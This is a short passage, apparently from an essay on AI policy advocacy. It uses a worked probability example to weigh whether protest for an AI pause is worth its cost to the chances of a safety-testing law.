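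Whether protest is worthwhile depends partly on which law matters most. Suppose experts working alone have a 30% chance of getting a law on safety testing and a 1% chance of getting a pause. Suppose also that protest raises the chance of a pause to 3%, but divides the parties and cuts the chance of the testing law to 25%. Protest is then worthwhile only if a pause would be at least two and a half times as valuable as the testing law. Someone who expects superintelligence to cause extinction would easily accept that trade-off. If protest raised the chances of both laws, as PauseAI expects, it would be worthwhile whichever law mattered more.
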